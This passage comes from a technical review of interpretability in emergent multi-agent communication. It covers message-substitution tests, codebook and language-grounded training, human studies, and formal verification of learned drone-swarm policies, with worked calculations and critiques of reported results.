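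For the other half of the analysis, they held the symbol fixed and looked up the receiver's preferred action in every cell. Following these actions from the center gives the path that the symbol produces. They published the paths for four symbols in a room without walls, where the sender had divided the 24 possible goal cells into four equal regions. Each symbol led the receiver through all six cells of its region before it revisited any. So the sender used each symbol for a region, and the receiver responded by searching that region in a particular order. The sender's table alone would not show that order.

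In *Pong* with three symbols, the sender's use of a symbol didn't match the receiver's response to it. The sender used one symbol for every goal left of the center. On receiving it, the receiver entered the left corridor and always turned the same way, either up or down depending on what it had learned. It based its actions only on its current cell and the symbol, so it couldn't return to the junction and try the other way. It reached the rest of the corridor only through the random moves that training required. "Left of the center" is a correct decoding of the sender's symbol, but someone relying on it would wrongly expect the receiver to search the whole left side.

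Other teams had several senders that chose their symbols independently. With two senders and two symbols each, the senders typically divided the map along different axes. For example, one distinguished up from down and the other left from right. With five senders, Kajić and colleagues replaced one sender's symbol at a time with a random one and ran 1,000 episodes. Performance fell by 28 to 88 percent, depending on the sender. In some teams with very large drops, one sender's symbol indicated which half of the map held the goal.

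The way an experimenter draws the replacement affects such figures. The channel sizes listed in the paper imply that each of the five senders had two symbols. A single random draw from two symbols leaves the message unchanged half the time, so it could reduce average performance by at most about half. The 88 percent drop suggests that the experimenters either always picked the other symbol or drew a new one at every step.

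### Picturing what the receiver expects

Substituting one message for another normally reveals only the receiver's behavior. In *Emergent Communication with World Models*, Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020) built a receiver whose expectations people can also inspect. They were concerned that messages become commands in standard designs. They held that an agent should act the same way whether it hears about an object or sees it.

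In their design, one part of the network combines the message with what the receiver currently sees and produces a list of numbers, called the belief. Training adjusts the belief to predict what the receiver will see later in the episode. The part that chooses actions uses the belief and the receiver's current view, but doesn't get the message directly. Another network, trained to turn such numbers back into images, can draw the belief as a picture.

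The experimenters tested this on a map with a forked path and a flag in one of the two corridors. The sender saw the whole map. The receiver saw one cell in each direction and had time to explore only one corridor, so without messages it would succeed half the time. When they drew the belief for different messages, the pictures showed part of the path to the flag, in either the left or right corridor.

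Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky describe these meanings as quite coarse. Only the flag's position changed between episodes, so the flag and the path to it always appeared together, and training did not require the network to separate them. They expect more varied maps to produce sharper pictures. The design also assumes that the sender is trustworthy and that objects stay where they are, and the second assumption would fail for a moving target.

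The pictures are a good source of hypotheses, but they don't replace testing the receiver's behavior. The receiver acts on the numbers, and a picture drawn from them may leave out something that affects what it does or include something that doesn't. The method also requires a receiver with this design, so an analyst can't apply it to a finished swarm that lacks one.

### Finding the part that matters

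When messages have several symbols, substitution can show which ones the receiver reads. In the earlier ASRD example, KAPX indicated a moving target in the north and KBPY one in the south. The second and fourth symbols always changed together, so a log can't show whether the runner reads both or only one of them.

Zhang and Emu describe a suitable test, which starts from a wrong message and restores one part of the right message at a time:

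restoration = (score with the part restored − score with the wrong message) / (score with the right message − score with the wrong message).

The score can be the probability that the runner flies north. Restoration is 1 if the part brings back the whole effect and 0 if it brings back none. Suppose the target is in the north and the analyst starts from KBPY. If the runner flies north when the fourth symbol is restored (KBPX) and south when the second is restored (KAPY), restoration is 1 for the fourth symbol and 0 for the second, so the runner reads the fourth.

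In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) applied substitution to a trained sender and receiver that used longer messages. The sender saw a private label, and the receiver had to choose an action from the message alone. Over six runs of 100,000 decisions each, the receiver was right 99.9 percent of the time with the true message, 50.3 percent with a shuffled message and 50.0 percent with no message. Replacing the message while holding the situation fixed changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average.

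In one run, Liu also compared the messages for even and odd labels position by position. The first symbol had almost the same distribution for both, and guessing even or odd from it alone would be correct at most 55 percent of the time. The second symbol differed almost completely between the two. The strong effect is unsurprising because the receiver had no other information. Liu does not claim that the symbols have meanings a person could read.

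An earlier attempt at this experiment found no effect, with accuracy at 50 percent and an estimated influence near zero. That run made only 79 updates to the networks, and a run with 12,500 updates succeeded. An analyst should therefore check that the agents have finished learning to use a channel before concluding that it is useless.

### Messages that the sender would never send

KBPX and KAPY never occur in the scout's code, so the runner's response to them may say little about how it handles real messages. This problem is hard to avoid even in fairly regular codes. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, trained a speaker to request colored blocks from a listener. These were its most common messages in one team:

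| | Yellow | Red | Maroon | Gray | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 7,6 | 2,6 | 4,6 | 5,6 | 8,6 |
| Two blocks | 7,0 | 2,0 | 4,0 | 5,0 | 8 |
| Three blocks | 7,3 | 2,3 | 4,3 | 1 | 9 |

An analyst would reasonably guess that 7 means yellow, 8 means blue and 0 means two. To test this, the analyst might change 7,0 to 8,0 and expect the listener to collect two blue blocks. But the speaker's usual message for two blue blocks is 8 alone. If the listener fails on 8,0, the guess about the symbols may be wrong, or the listener may have had little practice with that combination. Replacing the whole message with 8 avoids this ambiguity but no longer tests the symbols separately.

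A familiar message can also arrive in a situation where the sender would not have sent it. Statisticians say that the conditions being compared have common support when they cover the same cases. Liu checked for common support and reported an overlap of 0.94.

Another solution is to change what the sender sees and let it write its own message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with two language models, one of which needs a code from a table that only the other has. The experimenters swap an entry in the table, leave the first model's information unchanged, and test whether the first model's answer follows the swapped entry. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes changing an agent's own state and the other agent's state separately, and counting how often the agent's usual message changes.

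With the drones, the analyst would move the target from east to north, out of the runner's sight, and let the scout react. This guarantees a realistic message but leaves out forged and garbled ones, so an operator worried about an attacker has good reason to test symbols the scout would never send.

### Redundant messages, late effects and memory

Suppose three scouts all see the target in the north and send C, and the runner follows the majority. If an analyst replaces any one symbol with A, the runner still receives two Cs and goes north. An analyst who tests the scouts one at a time would conclude that none of them has any influence, though together they determine where the runner goes. The analyst has to replace two symbols at once to see their influence.

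Designers may want this redundancy because it protects the team against a faulty scout or a lost message. Agents can also develop it themselves. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) added noise to the channel in a communication game to study how agents cope with damaged messages. They describe redundancy as one way for a sender to get its information across. The more reliable such a team is, the less an analyst will learn from replacing single messages.

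Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky object to training agents to react immediately to every message, because a useful message may matter only many steps later. For example, if message C reaches a runner flying through a tunnel and causes it to turn north at the exit 20 steps later, one-step CIC is 0 because the message didn't affect the runner's next action.

In principle, the analyst can apply the CIC formula to the sequence of actions τ that follows the message:

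CIC over several steps = Σ p(m) · p(τ | m) · log [ p(τ | m) / p(τ) ].

However, with five possible actions at each step, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of 20 steps. No experiment can estimate a probability for each, so the analyst has to use a summary, such as the sector the runner reaches. The summary determines which effects the analyst can detect. If a false C makes the runner cross closed airspace on its way to the right sector, an analyst who measures only the final sector will miss it.

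Over many steps, the other drones also respond to the runner's new path and send different messages. If the analyst allows this, the result includes every indirect effect of the substitution. Replaying their original messages isolates the direct effect, but the runner may then receive reports that no longer match its position.

Past exchanges can also distort the results. Lowe and colleagues warn that a measure of influence is distorted unless the analyst holds fixed everything else that affects the receiver's action. This was easy in their main experiment, where each round was independent of earlier ones, but it is harder when the runner has a memory. Suppose the scout sends C at step 1 and again at step 5, and the runner decides on north at step 1. In the log, the second C always accompanies a flight north, although it has no effect.

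If the analyst restores the runner's memory and replaces the second C with A, the runner continues north, which correctly shows that the symbol at step 5 doesn't influence it in a real mission. If the analyst restores only the drones' positions and leaves the memory blank, the runner follows A, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the symbol does influence it.

### What a complete test would cost

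Consider a swarm of seven drones, each of which sends one of 128 symbols to each of the other six at every step of a 200-step mission. There are 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs of sender and receiver. Trying every symbol for every pair at every step takes

128 × 42 × 200 = 1,075,200

runs, including those that repeat the original symbol as a control. If the analyst follows each run for 20 steps, and the simulator computes 1,000 steps per second, this takes about six hours. That is practical, but it covers only one mission with one set of starting conditions.

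Replacing one message at a time can't show whether several messages carry the same information, so the analyst would also want to vary several together. Each drone receives six symbols at a time, each with 128 possible values, which gives 128⁶ = 4,398,046,511,104 combinations.

| Messages varied together | Tests per receiver at each step | Tests for the mission |
|---|---|---|
| One | 768 | 1.1 million |
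| Two | 245,760 | 344 million |
| All six | 4.4 trillion | 6.2 quadrillion |

Trying all the combinations for one receiver at one step would take 51 days at a million tests per second. Testing pairs is feasible, but if all six senders agree and the receiver follows the majority, changing two symbols still has no effect.

Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the sender's own policy, instead of trying every message, and measuring how the behavior of nearby agents changes over a limited number of steps. They left the details to future work. With ten samples in place of 128 symbols, the mission above needs 84,000 single substitutions. The samples are also messages that the sender might send in that situation, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar input.

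Sampling gives a good estimate of how much messages usually matter, but it can easily miss a rare message with a serious effect. If a scout sends a particular symbol once in 10,000 messages, 1,000 draws will miss it about 90 percent of the time. The analyst would need about 30,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of drawing it at least once. Drawing all symbols equally often solves this for single messages but not for combinations. If exactly one of the 4.4 trillion combinations is dangerous, a million random draws have about a one in 4.4 million chance of finding it.

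Sampling time steps carries the same risk when influence is as rare as Jaques and colleagues found. If messages matter at only two of the 200 steps, testing 20 random steps will miss both 81 percent of the time.

A decoding table can make the search smaller. If it sorts the 128 symbols into eight meanings, six senders can produce only 8⁶ = 262,144 combinations of meanings, and the analyst can test one example of each. This works only if symbols with the same decoded meaning have the same effect, which the analyst can check by substituting one for another. If a symbol acts like the others in clear weather but differently in fog, the analyst would miss the difference unless they also ran the check in fog.

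## Can agents be trained to send messages people can read?

Designers who control training can try to prevent agents from developing an unreadable code, rather than decode it afterwards. They can use a channel that restricts what the agents send, or a training objective that ties messages to what the agents observe or to human words.

### Picking from a codebook

The simplest restriction is a small alphabet, like the scout's A to D. Networks usually represent each symbol as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that symbol. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, compared one-hot messages with prototypes. Prototypes also come from a finite set, but each one is a vector of real numbers learned during training.

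Quantization turns the network's output into a prototype. Suppose the scout's codebook has four prototypes of two numbers each, the target is in the north, and the scout's network outputs (0.2, 0.9).

| Prototype | Vector | Squared distance from (0.2, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0.05 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1.45 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 3.65 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | 2.25 |

The scout picks the nearest prototype, number 1, and sends only that number, which takes two bits. The runner looks it up in its own copy of the codebook and feeds (0, 1) into its network.

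This step gets in the way of training by gradients. A slightly different output, such as (0.21, 0.9), still selects prototype 1, so the message stays the same and the gradient is zero. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, takes the gradient for (0, 1) and applies it to (0.2, 0.9), as if the scout had sent its output unchanged. A common training objective is then

L = L_task + ‖stop(z) − e‖² + β · ‖z − stop(e)‖².

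L_task is low when the team earns a high reward, z is the network's output, e is the nearest prototype, and stop(·) marks a value the algorithm treats as fixed. The second term moves the prototype toward the output, so (0, 1) might become (0.02, 0.99). The third term moves the output toward the prototype, and β sets how strongly.

Some prototypes are closer together than others, whereas one-hot vectors are all equally far apart. In the table, 1 lies closer to 2 and 4 than to 3. If neighboring sectors get neighboring prototypes, only 8 of the 24 possible codes remain. An analyst who works out that 1 means north then knows that 3 means south and has two codes left to choose between, compared with six if the symbols were one-hot.

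Karten and colleagues found this kind of structure in a game where a lost child sends its location on a 9-by-9 grid to a parent. The agents used only nine prototypes, each for its own patch of the grid. The distance between two prototypes accounted for about half the variation in the distance between their patches.

Even a discrete channel can allow a very large number of messages. The agents in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) send 32 bits per step. That allows about 4.3 billion different messages, far too many to tabulate unless the agents use only a few of them.

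### Can people learn the codes?

Karten and colleagues tested their prototypes on people. They recruited 106 participants online and kept 76, after excluding those who had incomplete sessions or failed attention checks. Each person played 20 rounds as the child and 20 as the parent, with a trained agent in the other role. The child sent one numbered token per round, and a round ended when the parent reached the child or after 20 steps. The participants had to work out what the tokens meant.

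Half of the people used prototypes, with similar ones close together on the screen. The other half used one-hot tokens in the same layout, but the tokens were shuffled differently for each person.

| Average steps per round | Prototypes | One-hot tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 12.74 | 13.64 |
| Person sends, agent searches | 13.09 | 14.54 |
| Agent sends, person searches | about 12.4 | about 12.7 |

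*The last row follows from the other two, since each person played both roles equally often.*

Prototypes helped when the person was sending messages (p = 0.001). The difference was not significant when the person was reading the agent's messages, which is what an operator would mostly do. Karten and colleagues suggest that people keep exploring when a message is useless, while the trained agent doesn't.

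Both groups had discrete messages, so the advantage must come from how the prototypes were arranged. The experiment didn't include a group without messages or a group with English messages, so it can't show how much the tokens helped the people who read them. Participants chose faster with practice, but the researchers did not directly observe the teams performing better.

A second experiment varied how much the agents sent. Of 142 recruits, 126 finished. Each participant drove one car through a junction with five to nine invisible cars driven by agents. Software translated the agents' prototypes into warning triangles on cells that another car might occupy, so participants didn't have to learn the code.

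| Messages the agents could send | Successful crossings | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| 50% | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
| 30% | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

People did better with fewer messages (p = 0.026). The statistical test treated 2,408 rounds as independent although each person contributed about 20, so it probably overstates the certainty. Still, these results give an operator no reason to want every message on the screen. The triangles also showed only where a car might be. Karten and colleagues found that the agents sent the same prototype whether they were about to drive on or brake.

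### Charging for information

The vector-quantized variational information bottleneck (VQ-VIB), one of the methods Du and colleagues use for comparison, combines a codebook with a charge for information. In outline, training maximizes

λ_U · reward + λ_I · informativeness − λ_C · I(o; m).

Informativeness measures how well someone could reconstruct the observation o from the message m, and I(o; m) is the mutual information between them, in bits. The designer chooses the three weights. A higher λ_C pushes the agents to make fewer distinctions, and a higher λ_I pushes them to describe more than the task requires.

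The penalty per bit can also make messages less reliable. Take the scout and runner with λ_U = 1, λ_I = 0 and a penalty of 0.3 per bit. A perfect code gets a reward of 1 and carries 2 bits, for a total of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Suppose instead that the scout sends a wrong symbol 23 percent of the time, choosing evenly among the three wrong ones. The runner then succeeds 77 percent of the time, but the messages carry only 0.86 bits, so the total rises to 0.77 − 0.26 = 0.51. Training would favor this less reliable scout, and an analyst with a perfect table of symbol meanings would be wrong about the target in nearly a quarter of cases. With a penalty of 0.1 per bit, the error rate that maximizes the total falls to 0.3 percent.

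Neither a codebook nor a charge determines which message stands for north. A short list does make formal verification easier, though.

### Tying messages to what the agents see

*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* adds a decoder, a network that tries to restore the sender's information from the message alone. If h is the sender's encoded observation and ĥ is the decoder's reconstruction, the objective has the form

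L = L_task + λ · ‖h − ĥ‖².

The scout can't make the second term small by sending the same message for every target, so it has an incentive to describe what it sees even before the runner has learned to respond.

The paper calls the result a grounded common language. The agents share it, but a person still doesn't know what each message means, because any permutation of the messages leaves the loss unchanged as long as the decoder reverses the permutation. Lo, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* that this method discards the decoder after training. A designer could keep the decoder, but its output is an estimate of the network's internal numbers, which a person would still have to interpret.

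The reconstruction term also gives every number in h the same weight. Suppose the target's sector affects only one of h's 100 numbers, all equally variable. A message that conveys the other 99 perfectly but omits the sector still removes 99 percent of the error.

Lo and colleagues start from the idea that agents in the same situation should send similar messages. For each message m, they collect its positives, which are the messages that any agent sent in the same episode within five steps of it. The loss for m is

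− average over positives h of log [ exp(m · h / η) / Σ exp(m · k / η) ],

where k runs over all the other messages in the training batch, including those from other episodes. All the vectors have length 1, so the product m · h is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The constant η is 0.1. For example, if m has a product of 0.9 with a single positive and 0.1 with each of two messages from other episodes, the loss is 0.0007. If the product with the positive is only 0.2, the loss is 0.55, and training pulls the two messages together.

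In three grid tasks, with six training runs each, these agents learned faster and reached better final performance than agents with autoencoders. They also did better than agents trained by differentiable inter-agent learning, the gradient method of Foerster and colleagues. Only the contrastive loss trained the part of the network that produces messages. When Lo and colleagues also let the task reward shape the messages, performance generally got worse.

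They also report that different agents responded to the same observation with more similar messages. An analyst might then need only one decoding table for a whole swarm instead of one per drone. But the analyst would still have to compile that table, because rotating all the messages together leaves every product m · h the same, so the loss doesn't depend on which vector means north. Encoding anything that stays constant during an episode and differs between episodes lowers the loss, and this could be the target's position or the layout of the walls.

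### Adding English words to the training

Agents learn the code a person would expect only if their training includes human words. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) combined a referential game with a labeling task, in which the sender learned the conventional names of objects. Many of the sender's symbols then corresponded directly to labels. In the experiments, people also took the receiver's place and chose between two pictures. Karten and colleagues cite this work to support their observation that agents trained toward human language often do worse with people than with other agents.

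A method called LangGround applies the idea to agents that act in a world. Language-model agents first play the task and write messages to each other. Another model turns each of their sentences into a vector r, and training pulls the trained agent's message m toward the sentence that a language-model agent wrote in the same situation:

L = L_task + λ · (1 − cos(m, r)).

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The last term applies only if the stored data contain the agent's current observation and action.

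Du and colleagues developed this into a method called GLC, which combines the approaches described so far. Its agents send discrete symbols, and a separate network converts each symbol into a vector for comparison with English. The objective is

L = L_policy + λ_A · L_align + λ_R · L_recon + λ_C · L_contra,

with terms for the task, the English sentences, reconstruction and agreement between agents. The sentences came from GPT-4 agents, which supplied between 1,362 and 1,874 examples per task.

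A person can read a GLC message by looking up the stored sentence with the nearest vector. One group of messages, from agents in a particular cell that couldn't see the prey, corresponded to "moving right from (B, 3)". Du and colleagues compared the sentences found this way with what GPT-4 had written in the same situations. The sentences had BLEU scores between 0.51 and 0.65 on three tasks, where 1 is a perfect match. However, "moving left from (B, 3)" would still get partial credit when the correct sentence is "moving right from (B, 3)", because only one word differs.

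In one of these tasks, removing the language term but keeping the discrete symbols lowered BLEU from 0.65 to 0.04. This is weak evidence that discrete messages aren't readable by themselves, because the lookup would most likely have failed even if each symbol had stood for exactly one cell. The contrastive loss still shaped the network that converts symbols into vectors, but without the language term, nothing trained those vectors to be close to the matching English sentences. A fairer test would freeze the finished code and then train a dictionary for it.

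Discrete messages give an analyst a list that may be short enough to study, but they don't show what each message means. Two studies give better evidence of this. In Lazaridou and colleagues' second study, agents in one game succeeded with just 13 messages that had no obvious meaning. In Karten and colleagues' study, participants did worse with shuffled tokens than with prototypes.

Looking up the nearest sentence has a further weakness, because it always produces a sentence, whatever the message. Du and colleagues varied how many of the possible situations had English examples during training:

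| Situations with English examples | Cosine similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A low cosine similarity could warn an operator that the sentence is unreliable, but only if the software displays the score. Because the correct sentence is unknown during operation, the software would have to use the similarity to the nearest stored sentence.

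*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* avoids the lookup by having agents send the words themselves. A program written by the experimenters describes each observation in a short phrase, such as "Prey North". The sender learns to reproduce these phrases by minimizing

− Σ log p(word | observation, earlier words).

A contrastive loss trains the receiver's network to match phrases with observations. In the predator-prey task, the entire vocabulary is "Prey", "North", "South", "East", "West" and "Center".

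Teams using their own phrases did about as well as teams that received the program's perfect descriptions. This suggests that the agents mostly described their observations correctly, though rare false reports would barely affect average performance.

### Do receivers act on the words as a person would expect?

The same experimenters tested this by inserting messages by hand. They placed trained agents in an empty predator-prey map, announced prey in the north, south, east or west, and compared the probability of each action with its probability without a message:

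change = p(action | message) / p(action | no message) − 1.

The agents generally became more likely to move in the announced direction. The effect was less clear for "Prey West", which the experimenters attribute to the agents' tendency to go left when they receive no message.

The measure makes such a case hard to judge. If a message raises the probability of going left from 0.6 to 0.9, the relative change is 0.5, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 gives a relative change of 3, even though both messages add 0.3 to the probability. Reporting this difference alongside the ratio would show whether "west" really has less effect than the other words.

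This is direct evidence that receivers respond to the words, but the test covered four simple messages and measured only the next action of agents from one team, on a map with nothing else to react to. A person would expect "Prey North" to matter less to an agent that can see prey right next to it. An operator would want to test that, and whether an agent already at the northern edge of the map takes "north" to mean a place or a direction to fly.

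Messages that only resemble English give weaker grounds for such expectations. LangGround's messages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the reference sentences, according to Du and colleagues. A message vector of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 has a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to the sentence's vector. That component may be harmless noise or something the receivers have learned to use, and a reader couldn't tell which from the nearest sentence.

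In GLC, the receivers process the symbol through a different network and don't get the vector that resembles English. No term in the objective compares their response with the sentence's meaning. The language term affects what the sender puts into its symbols, but the receivers may respond to those symbols in ways that don't match the sentences. The substitution test described earlier would work here without changes, using the nearest sentence to make the prediction.

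Du and colleagues instead tested whether trained agents could work with an unfamiliar partner. They teamed two trained agents with one GPT-4 agent, which stood in for a human, and used software to translate messages in both directions. In two of the tasks, three agents had to find prey on a 5-by-5 grid. They could see nearby cells in one task, but in the other they could not see the prey until they reached its cell. In the third task, three specialists had to discover and share the color sequences of bombs to defuse them.

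| Team | Search with some vision | Blind search | Bomb disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLC + GPT-4 | 7.85 | 14.23 | 18.70 |
| LangGround + GPT-4 | 8.51 | 15.52 | 23.20 |
| Autoencoder + GPT-4 | 10.26 | 17.67 | 20.34 |
| No communication + GPT-4 | 10.72 | 20.21 | 31.15 |
| GPT-4 agents only | 6.79 | 11.47 | 15.96 |

*Average steps to finish, over 24 episodes per team. Lower is better.*

The results vary widely between episodes. Calculated from the reported spreads, GLC's lead over the autoencoder is about 2.8 standard errors in the blind search, but only 1.5 with some vision and 0.7 in bomb disposal. The blind search ends after 20 steps, so its reported average of 20.21 must be wrong or follow a different counting rule.

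Language training therefore helped agents work with an unfamiliar partner in at least one task. It is uncertain how well this carries over to people, because GPT-4 agents also wrote the training sentences. All the mixed teams were slower than teams of only GPT-4 agents.

*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* mixed agents from separate training runs of the same method. The success rate of agents that sent words fell moderately but was still the highest. Agents that sent vectors resembling English embeddings lost about as much as agents without any language training. Those vectors had only four numbers each, so LangGround's much longer vectors might do better. Part of the loss may come from agents in different runs learning to move differently, which a shared vocabulary can't fix.

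### What readability costs in performance

Karten and colleagues measured how performance changed when agents sent prototypes instead of continuous vectors. At an easy traffic junction, the success rate was 99.3 percent with either. At a harder junction, prototypes lowered success from 99.7 to 95.9 percent and lengthened training from 675 to 927 epochs. Limiting how often the agents could send messages lowered success further, to 94.7 percent. The failure rate therefore rose from 0.3 percent to 4.1 and then 5.3 percent. In two versions of a predator-prey game, prototypes reduced the average reward by 3 and 7 percent. Each figure comes from only three training runs.

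Training toward English often came with better performance. Du and colleagues report these averages for teams trained with a single method:

| Method | Trained toward English | Bits per message | Search with some vision | Blind search | Bomb disposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | Yes | 32 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| LangGround | Yes | 8,192 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| IC3Net | No | 8,192 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 20.4 |
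| Autoencoder | No | 24 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| VQ-VIB | No | 58 | 7.2 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| No communication | No | 0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 |

*Average steps to finish. Lower is better.*

IC3Net sends continuous vectors without grounding. LangGround beat it in all three tasks, by a wide margin in the blind search. VQ-VIB did worse than no communication when the agents had some vision, but it beat LangGround at bomb disposal. Removing the language term from GLC lengthened the blind search from 9.13 to 10.87 steps.

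The language term may have made these teams faster by teaching them something about good play, rather than by making their messages readable. The stored sentences come from GPT-4 agents that can already play the game, and a sentence such as "moving right from (B, 3)" includes the agent's next move. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could apply one fixed rotation to all the English vectors. The targets would contain the same information, but nobody could look them up in a collection of English sentences.

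More pressure toward English didn't always help. When Du and colleagues kept every term's weight fixed throughout training, doubling the language term's weight from 0.5 to 1 lengthened the blind search from 9.62 to 10.21 steps and the search with some vision from 5.28 to 5.42. It shortened bomb disposal from 21.55 to 20.85 steps. They conclude that complex tasks benefit from a stronger language term. But the paper gives three different averages for the complete system on the blind search (7.63, 8.7 and 9.13 steps), so differences of half a step are weak evidence.

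The agents that sent actual words ended up ahead of all the other methods in five tasks. They also sent less, averaging 1.19 words per message, while the other agents sent two or four decimal numbers. However, the agents that sent words struggled early in training on a task where two agents had to find landmarks of the same color. In that task, the agents whose vectors resembled English did about as badly as agents that couldn't communicate, while agents with an unrestricted learned code nearly matched those that sent words. This is the clearest case in which a team lost most of the benefit of communicating because its messages were made to resemble English.

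The teams with readable, hand-written vocabularies succeeded partly because the experimenters knew what was worth saying and deliberately limited each vocabulary to what mattered for the task. Agents that sent their raw observations, which contain everything they see, did worse than every variant that used these vocabularies.

Pairs with a fixed code were slower in Zhang's treasure game, perhaps partly because the symbols didn't directly report the sender's position. A swarm's designers could similarly leave out words for conditions they fail to anticipate. For example, a scout whose only words are "target" and the four directions can't warn the runner about a crosswind, and a performance test in calm weather won't show how much that hurts the team's performance.

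## Can a team's behavior be verified without translating its messages?

The engineer can't feasibly try every symbol in every position for a swarm, as they could for the runner and the closed sector, so they have to check a simplified model of the swarm. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal built such a model for teams of simulated drones.

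Most of their results concern teams of five or seven drones that have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell. It can detect a target up to two cells away, and it sends one of 128 symbols to the drones within eight cells. The drones learned their code with VQ-VIB, the codebook method that penalizes the amount of information in messages.

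### Four stages from network to proof

The first stage prepares inputs for a decision tree, which maps a situation to an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest target is within three cells. Trees given only the 14 numbers in a drone's raw observation matched the drone's network 78.2 percent of the time, so Farooq and Iqbal computed 50 features, including distances to targets and boundaries, the symbols received from up to four neighbors, and the time remaining.

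In the second stage, an algorithm fits a tree for each drone to 100,000 logged decisions. On 20,000 further decisions, the trees for a five-drone team picked the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time, a share called distillation fidelity. Each tree contains about 1,800 questions, too many for a person to read. For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting only the 8 to 15 questions that lead to collision-prone outcomes.

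Copying a network into a tree began with single agents. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used the method to produce a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended it to teams. They warn that trees fitted separately for each agent don't reliably capture coordination, so they fit all the trees jointly. They also intend the trees to replace the networks in operation, so a proof about the trees would cover the program that runs. Farooq and Iqbal's drones keep their networks, so any result about the trees would still have to be shown to hold for the networks.

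The third stage translates the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in systems that change at random. PRISM needs a finite list of states, so the translation expresses every question in whole numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The starting positions are random. So are the trees' mistakes: where a series of questions ends, the model usually takes the tree's action, but sometimes takes a different one, depending on how often the tree matched the network there. The engineer then states requirements as formulas, such as

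P≤0.01 [◇ collision].

The symbol ◇ means "at some point", so this formula requires the probability of a collision during the mission to be at most 1 percent. A □ in its place would mean "at every point".

A model of the whole team would be too large, so the fourth stage checks the drones two at a time. Every collision involves a pair, which gives

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide),

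where the sum covers 10 pairs in a team of five and 21 in a team of seven. The other drones still influence each pair, so the model includes them as random movers. Their movements follow frequencies from 1,000 simulated missions, sorted into 48 kinds of situation by map region, number of neighbors and distance. The whole check took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

| Messages | Fidelity | Requirements met | Time |
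|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB (symbols) | 97.9% | 16 of 18 | 52 min |
| TarMAC (vectors) | 86.3% | 14 of 18 | 3 h 12 min |
| CommNet (vectors) | 84.7% | 13 of 18 | 2 h 48 min |

*Results for five drones.*

Sorting the vectors into clusters doesn't explain the vectors' lower fidelity, because trees fitted to the original vectors reached only 85.1 percent. Such a tree tests one number at a time, so it may poorly copy a network that responds to combinations of 64 numbers. The comparison favors discrete messages but doesn't isolate their effect, because the three kinds of network also differ in other ways.

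### Do the results carry over to the networks?

For five drones, the model gives a collision probability of 0.3 percent, and Farooq and Iqbal report that all five safety requirements are met. They also derive a worst-case limit for the networks. If a tree and its network disagree in a share ε of decisions, and a mission has H steps, then

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H · ε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2.

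Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this limit rules nothing out, because it is above 1, the highest possible probability. The term 200 × 0.021 is the average number of steps per mission at which a drone's tree and network would choose different actions. To guarantee a collision probability below 1 percent with this method, the tree would have to match the network in 99.9965 percent of decisions.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 missions and compared six of the 18 requirements.

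| Event | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The networks did better on all six, so the model's estimates were cautious, although the method does not guarantee this. A collision rate of 0.2 percent is about 20 collisions in 10,000 missions, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.1 percentage points. For missions like the simulated ones, this measured rate is better evidence about the networks than the tree model provides, and it requires neither trees nor a translation. The comparison left out two of the five safety requirements and every requirement that mentions messages.

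For seven drones, the model's collision probability is 0.41 percent. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that treating the other drones as random movers adds an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for all 21 pairs, and write that this leaves the result well below the 1 percent limit. But adding 1.68 points to 0.41 percent gives 2.09 percent, which is above the limit. The 0.08 figure comes from a test of how halving the number of simulated missions changed the collision probability for the whole team, so multiplying it by 21 may be unnecessary, but a change observed in one test isn't an upper limit on the error.

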